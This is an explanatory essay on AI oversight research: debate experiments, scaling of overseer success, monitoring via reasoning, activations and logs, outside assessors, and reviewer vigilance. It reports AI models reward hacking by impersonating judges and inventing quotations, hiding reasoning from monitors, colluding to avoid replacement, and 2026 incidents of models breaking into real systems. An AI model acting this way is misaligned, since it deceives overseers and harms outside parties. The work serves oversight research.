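Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI systems, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

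Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where the judge could also question the AI, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The debate group started out doing worse than guessing, so its members would have improved to about 50% just by flipping a coin. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could also be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it works better than consultancy.

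Judges who were more confident were more often right. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time. A reviewer could therefore act on confident verdicts and investigate the others further. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

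A debater can also win votes in ways unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and identify the culprit. One AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither was supposed to invent evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four rhetorical tricks: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or leading with a favourable piece of information to anchor the judge's view.

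On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect. They also gave the tricks to only one side, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters used them.

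Only 30% of people could tell which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who explained their choice, though the first group may simply have been more careful readers.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

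### Experiments with AI judges

People are too slow to judge every debate in a large training run, so developers would probably use weaker AI models to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

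Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when debate helps. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy could agree or disagree, so neither had to defend an answer it had not chosen. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the copy that proposed the solution.

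Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also examined how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checks for itself in consultancy | Judge checks for itself in debate |
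|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

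Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain in the table shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. But the explanation is plausible, and it poses a problem for a reviewer far less capable than the AI under review. As the gap between critic and judge widens, the judge could learn more from the critic but may find its claims harder to check.

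Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit, so the judge seems to have needed criticism and not just more argument.

### What happens when developers train debaters to win

The critics in those experiments had no reward for fooling the judge, but training can give them one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in the main training runs.

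When the model only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In debate training, a single model played both proponent and critic, and whatever one role gained, the other lost. The judge stayed about as accurate as before. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held steady, while training without a critic peaked at 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because developers who do not know the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

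Kenton and colleagues got this result only after they limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse the proponent of misreading the problem. Letting the proponent reply brought its accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that replies did not help, but their critics had not learned to bluff. Replies may be worth adding mainly when critics have learned to win dishonestly and the judge cannot detect it.

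### Success rates across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other AI's is H, the overseer wins with probability

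1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. So for each game, the researchers had many models play both roles and plotted each model's two ratings against its general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote to compare models. They expected the ratings to stay flat for models too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line, and then level off once models played perfectly, as happens in noughts and crosses.

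"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated an overseer's chance of success against an AI 400 Elo points ahead in general ability. In debate, where the overseer is the judge, it was 51.7%. It was 13.5% in Mafia, where players have to identify a liar in their group, 10.0% at spotting sabotage hidden in code, and 9.4% at stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the other games' rates, but this overstates its advantage, because a judge who guesses gets half of all debates right and guessing almost never works in the other games. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, debate scores about 3. Its estimated success rate approaches 50% as the capability gap grows further.

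Encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. With the hidden sabotage, however, the attacker's rating rose faster than the overseer's. Engels and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, and had to assume that the straight-line trends continue for more capable models.

### Chains of overseers

A large gap in capability might be easier to cross in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

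The example chain below assumes that an overseer beats an AI of equal general ability 91% of the time, a 400-point advantage, and that the target AI is 800 points ahead of the overseer. It also assumes that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
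| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps succeeds much more often than a single step, but it still fails two times out of three. With eight steps, each step is safer, but the extra chances to fail outweigh that gain. The overseer also needs its initial advantage. If it won only half of its games against an equal, it would succeed about 1% of the time with one step and slightly less often with two.

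A dependable chain would need far more reliable steps. For ten steps to have a 95% chance of all succeeding, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Winning the game would also have to make the next model trustworthy enough to serve as an overseer. Catching a model's sabotage is not enough, because someone still has to retrain the model and confirm that the retraining worked.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, which Engels and colleagues warn may not be true. If the second model in a chain deceives the first, it will be trusted to oversee the third and may not try to catch that model's misconduct.

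### Shared errors

Even honest models may make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice tests. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers measured how much more two models agreed than chance would predict. They counted two wrong answers as agreement only if the answers were the same. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

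Across nine AI judges and 39 other models, the judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a Llama model's as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

If the critic in a debate is prone to the same errors as the proponent and the judge, all three could overlook the same flaw, and nobody would object. The critic and proponent would also agree if the work were sound, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart from their agreement alone.

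Goel and colleagues found a correlation in multiple-choice answers, but it may not hold in debate or long written work, which they did not test. Elasky and colleagues used copies of the proponent as critics, yet in all five pairings the model recognised correct solutions better than it produced them. A model asked to check an answer can evidently catch some mistakes it would make itself.

A panel of different models may catch more mistakes than copies of one model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. On panels of several different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from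 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given the judges on the mixed panels different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. If models' mistakes keep growing more alike, mixing them will help less.

A reviewer can check how similar two models are by comparing their past answers to questions whose solutions it knows. It can then choose a critic that is good at the task but makes different mistakes from the proponent. This comparison only reveals shared errors on questions that somebody could answer, so the models might still share errors on harder ones.

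### Collusion

Two debaters could also cooperate to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their study. The usual reply is that debaters have no reason to cooperate because one can gain only what the other loses, so a debater that keeps quiet about a flaw in its opponent's argument gives up its own reward.

The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who instructed the proponent to give wrong answers. During training, the proponent stopped following this instruction and went back to solving the problems correctly. In one version with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to mislead. The proponent's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate training, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge did worse.

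Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The models were following an instruction to mislead rather than a goal of their own, and training had time to weaken the instruction's effect. Two models that each had a goal stronger than winning, such as avoiding replacement, might behave differently. Copies of one model might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the other would do. If they could tell when they were being trained, they might argue honestly then and cooperate only in real use.

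Li and colleagues' protocol offers a partial defence against collusion where the critic's job is simple enough for ordinary software. A program that picks papers at random cannot collude, but it also cannot explain what is wrong with the paper it has picked, so the judge has to work that out alone.

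## Information that does not come through the agent's own account

In a debate, almost everything the judge hears comes from an AI that is trying to win. But reviewers can also learn about a model from evidence that no AI wrote for them. A company can copy its model, rerun the copy from any point in a task, record every command it gives, and measure the activity inside the network while it works.

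In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expected AI to be easier to control than people are. Parents and employers usually manage to influence people without being able to read or edit their brains. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and can cheaply run experiments on it that would be impossible or unethical with people. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues were more cautious in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), arguing that reviewers can look for bad intentions in models that reason in ordinary language, but that changes in training could take this opportunity away.

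Sceptics reply that a reviewer can read a model's numbers without understanding them. A complete scan of a witness's brain would not help a judge who did not know what a lie looks like on a scan. People also understand one another partly because they are alike, and a reviewer cannot assume that a model's motives resemble human ones. The powers also belong to whoever holds the model, so a regulator has them only if the company shares them.

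### Running an incident again

Anthropic used most of these powers to investigate the 2026 incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July. By September, after a fuller investigation, it had concluded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

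In one experiment, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan. Investigators can't test a human suspect this way because the suspect remembers the crime.

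The investigators also returned to the point just before the model committed to publishing the package and changed what it saw. With stronger signs of a real network, the share of copies that said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% still acted outside the test environment, much the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped every copy from publishing the package by the original route, and even then 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

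Rerunning can also correct a favourable impression. A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's system, recognised the company as real and stopped. A supervisor who saw an employee do that would probably give the employee's conscience some credit. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed roughly 120 actions to reach an even chance. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

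These experiments also have weaknesses. A copy that starts halfway through an incident inherits the earlier misconduct and may continue it for that reason. Another model had to invent the outside systems' responses, and a copy might notice that it is being tested. Comparisons between two versions of the same rerun are more reliable than the result from either one alone, because many of these flaws affect both.

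### Written reasoning

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People read some of this text, and companies use other models to monitor the rest. The reasoning can reveal things the actions do not. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the research model's break-in, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, and not because of the commands or their results.

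In 2025 a company could rely quite heavily on reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report on sabotage that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. When told to pursue a harmful side task in secret, Opus 4 was "completely incapable" of leaving the task out of its extended reasoning. A few months later, Opus 4.6 usually left the side task out of its reasoning.

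Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity suggested it was aware of being tested, without any mention in its reasoning, 6.5% of the time. The second figure depends on imperfect tools, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would probably have missed most cases of test awareness.

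A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that would otherwise have been right. When Anthropic gave a monitor the full record of the PyPI incident, the monitor accepted Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated, and it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A model's answers to direct questions also depend on who it expects to read them. During reruns, investigators interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in general, and 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. It usually withdrew the admission when pressed to explain why it was continuing despite the possible harm. It stopped or cut back what it was doing in only 7% of these cases.

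Written reasoning is therefore only partly an independent channel. The delegate writes it, but usually to work something out, and it stays informative as long as nothing in training rewards the model for how the reasoning looks. Companies have found this hard to guarantee. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It changed its methods for later models, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that configuration errors had caused some training runs to use the reasoning. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to prevent this from happening again.

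An outside reviewer who reads a model's reasoning should also ask for the model's training history. Without it, the reviewer cannot tell whether the reasoning shows no misconduct because there was none or because the model learned to leave it out.

### Internal activations

A model's internal activity is a huge list of numbers, called activations, that the network computes as it produces each piece of text. Researchers read activations with tools that are partly guesswork. Anthropic's main tool translates them into ordinary language. A simpler one measures how closely they resemble the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

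In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated 234 times. In 44 of these cases (19%), the translated activations suggested that the surroundings were real. The simpler tool also found slightly more activity associated with words such as "perhaps" than in comparable passages, although the model wrote nothing tentative. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not express.

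Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the translating tool's output is sometimes made up and can be ambiguous. In about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the tool repeatedly described something like building a justification for continuing. That could reflect a hidden motive, or it could just describe the text accurately, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

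Blind audits are a better test of such tools, because the organisers know what there is to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers in training. One supposed quirk was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these quirks and not to admit it. Four teams that knew none of this then looked for anything wrong with the model.

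The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result supports giving auditors more than conversation with the model, but it does not show how much access to the internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading activations sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained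 the hidden behaviour into the model. A good score on one set of planted problems may therefore be weak evidence that an investigator would find a problem that arose by accident.

Apollo Research argues that a signal in a model's activations is harder to train away than one in its answers. This seems likely, since a model does not produce its activations for a reader. But the reviewer sees only another program's interpretation of them, and that program may be wrong in ways nobody can check. If a company used these interpretations to decide which behaviour to reward, it could lose this source of information, just as it could lose written reasoning.

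For now, Anthropic's investigators trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than activations because they have more experience interpreting them. That is understandable, but their experience doesn't ensure that what the agent writes is honest.

### Logs that nobody has read

An action log records the commands an agent gives, the systems it contacts and what they send back. If software that the model cannot alter keeps the log, the log's contents do not depend on the model's account. Unusual data transfers alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its July incident.

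A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and did not name the organisations.

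Fortune reported that month that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The police website had marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Presumably Anthropic had a record of the tip from the moment the model sent it, but no one read the record at the time. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which in Manheim and Homewood's terms replaces some oversight with control.

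Anthropic admitted in August that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A sample can easily miss rare events. The four hacking incidents that Anthropic has disclosed involved seven runs. A company that read a random 5% of its transcripts would have had only about a 30% chance of reading at least one of the seven.

Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to alert it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

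Anthropic found those three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

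At five minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 380 years of full-time work to read, so people have to trust an AI to read them. In this case, the AI came from the same family as the models under review, which made the reading less independent of the delegate than the log itself was. A company can reduce this problem by having another developer's model do part of the reading, or by planting known incidents among the transcripts to see how many the reader finds.

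A log can also become less independent as companies hand more record-keeping to agents. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and mislabelling transcripts, as examples of failures that developers should learn to measure. It is safer to let an agent write its own notes but keep the original log where the agent cannot access it.

Even a complete and accurate log may not show whether an action was harmful. The research model's commands looked much like those of an ordinary exercise, and the difference was that some of the machines belonged to somebody else. In Anthropic's tests, a safeguard that approves or blocks actions one at a time would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

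### Outside assessors with inside access

An outside assessor can compare what a company publishes with what the company knows. METR's work on Anthropic is the most detailed example so far. METR was overseeing the company, and mainly asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

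Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

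The internal data let METR include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The additional models also made it harder to argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, as a reader could still have argued from the public models alone.

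METR could also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Someone who read only the public version could have thought the figure was 1.3. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, so checking it for falsehoods would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly justifies the wording.

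This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could tell the public much less. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This may be true, and publishing the evidence could have worsened the problem METR was studying. But outsiders cannot check the reason without seeing the evidence.

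As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated permission to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This made the gaps visible, unlike the omissions in an ordinary company report. Readers still have to take METR's word for what was in the gaps, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

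METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its judgement is worth relying on. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

METR's independence still has limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, which METR did mostly for data analysis. A model with an interest in the outcome would have had a small opportunity to influence METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR also receives access and computing credits from other large AI companies, and it might lose that access if it treated them too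 harshly.

Companies have begun to make such arrangements more permanent. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, whose access is backed by law, the assessors at both companies are there because the companies agreed to let them in.

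Access to a company's records does not necessarily include access to its models' internals. Apollo Research argues that assessors now need both, because they learn too little from ordinary testing when a model can recognise a test. In Apollo's experiment with OpenAI, editing out a model's remarks about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. An assessor who could only send the model questions could not have run that experiment.

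Apollo asks for access to raw reasoning and activations, permission to retrain models, and versions with weaker safety training. If a company's own staff used some form of access in their tests, Apollo wants outside assessors to have an equivalent unless the company can show that they do not need it. Apollo has an interest in this proposal, since it is one of the organisations that would get the access. But its argument fits its experience with Claude Opus 4.6, which it could not assess in the time it had. Because companies worry about leaks, Apollo suggests doing the most sensitive work in isolated environments.

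### How much a second channel adds

A reviewer with two imperfect channels can catch what either one misses, but only if they tend to miss different things. Suppose each channel misses a share m of harmful actions, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both miss the same action is

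m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance if the channels are independent, and the second is the increase due to their shared weaknesses. If each channel misses 20% of harmful actions, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss | Share of one channel's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 8% |

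At a correlation of 0.9, the second channel adds little. A much worse channel can be more useful if its misses are independent of the first channel's. If it missed 40% of harmful actions, the two together would leave 8% undetected, compared with 12% with the better channel at a correlation of 0.5.

In Anthropic's tests of its safeguards, the monitor that read whole transcripts would have missed Mythos 5's incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning, but would have caught the research model's and one involving Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguard that judged actions one at a time would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but probably not the research model's. Together, the two would have covered all three incidents. The correlation between their failures is −0.5, though three incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate.

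The formula assumes that a reviewer reads each channel separately and raises the alarm if either looks bad. If one monitor reads both, a misleading channel can make it overlook warning signs in the other. This happened when seeing the agent's reasoning cut the share of actions the monitor flagged from 50% to 1%. A separate monitor that never sees the reasoning would avoid this.

Outside assessors can also share a company's blind spots. If METR and Anthropic's own staff both study transcripts that a Claude model selected, both will miss whatever it left out. A company can plant known problems and record which channels miss each one to estimate how often they miss the same problems, but the estimate only covers problems that somebody thought to plant.

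Each added channel of information also produces false alarms. If a second channel wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it could add up to 4.8 million false alarms in a set of 481 million. People who see that many may start to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic has found that its staff sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

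## When review becomes a formality

Staff who have begun to dismiss valid warnings may still read reports and sign approvals as before, so their work looks like careful review, perhaps even to them. A company therefore has to measure its review to know whether it has become a formality.

### Measuring nominal review

The measure compares how often the reviewer rejects bad conduct (the catch rate) with how often the reviewer rejects good conduct (the false rejection rate). If the two rates are equal, an approval gives no information about whether the conduct was good.

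Suppose 1% of an AI's actions are bad, and the reviewer catches 60% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer approves 400 bad ones and 94,050 good ones, so about 0.42% of the approved actions are bad, less than half the original rate. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the bad actions and still rejects 5% of the good ones, 950 of the 95,000 approved actions are bad, which is the same 1% as with no review.

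In general, with a catch rate c and a false rejection rate f,

odds of bad conduct after approval = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

The share of actions a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of how useful the review is. The useful reviewer in the example rejects 5.55% of all actions and the useless one rejects 5%, a difference a manager would hardly notice. A strict reviewer who rejects 95% of good and bad actions alike is just as uninformative as the useless one.

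The catch rate is much harder to measure than the false rejection rate. People whose good work is rejected often complain, but a bad action that reviewers approve looks like a good one. Until January 2009, the surveillance court caught none of the NSA's false reports about its alert list, and it could not have learned this from any statistic it kept.

### Planting errors

An employer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds. With 20 planted errors, the useful reviewer above would find about 12 and the useless one about one. Without planting, a reviewer would have to check about 2,000 actions to encounter 20 errors, and somebody would need to know which 20 were bad. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who finds 12 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

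*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make planted errors, which it calls sentinels. The employer can alter an AI's output before the reviewer sees it. This is easy on a large scale, but the result may not look like a mistake the AI would make. The employer can also reuse real AI mistakes that somebody has already corrected. These look natural but are in limited supply. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two, because the test fails if reviewers can recognise a planted error without checking the work.

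A more basic limit of the method is that employers can plant only errors they can think of, and any old mistakes they reuse are ones somebody managed to find. Suppose half of an AI's bad actions are of familiar kinds, which the reviewer catches 60% of the time, and half are of kinds nobody has thought of, which the reviewer catches 5% of the time. An estimate based on the planted errors would put the risk after approval at 0.42%, but the reviewer actually catches only 32.5% of bad actions, so the true risk is about 0.71%.

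The share of unfamiliar errors will presumably grow as AI becomes more capable than the people who plant errors to test reviewers. Another AI could invent subtler errors to plant, but people would then have to trust its judgment about which ones were really errors. A bad result is therefore more conclusive than a good one. Reviewers who miss planted errors are unlikely to catch errors their employer couldn't have thought to plant.

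### Why reviewers stop looking

Review can become a formality long before there is a large capability gap, if the AI rarely fails. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a reviewer whose AI is almost always right spends most of the day confirming correct work, so an employer has to pay more and more to keep the reviewer vigilant. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

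In a simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, the bonus needed to keep a reviewer careful rises quickly as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose catching a share e of the AI's errors takes effort that costs the reviewer the equivalent of e²/2 dollars per task, so catching 60% costs 18 cents. The employer cannot see effort, so it pays a bonus for every finished task that turns out to be correct. The reviewer collects that bonus whenever the AI was right, so effort earns something extra only when the AI was wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of tasks, the bonus has to be $6 per correct task to make catching 60% of errors worthwhile for the reviewer. At an error rate of 1% it has to be $60, and at 0.1%, $600.

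Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost rises without limit as errors become rarer, although it may rise more slowly under a better rule.

Planted errors can solve the problem as well as measure it. Suppose 5% of tasks contain a planted error, and the reviewer earns $12 for each one corrected. Since the reviewer cannot tell which tasks contain them, it pays to check every task with the same care. The employer gets a 60% catch rate for an average of 36 cents per task, however rarely the AI fails. This is a large saving, but Yin and colleagues assumed a formula for how reviewers respond to pay and did not observe real reviewers. Planted errors also don't help a reviewer who tries hard and still cannot see the error.

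According to Wharton, a rational company might instead delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Wharton also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors.

Reviewers also lose the skill to review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI without writing any. The lawyer may eventually stop noticing when somebody has strategically left out a clause.

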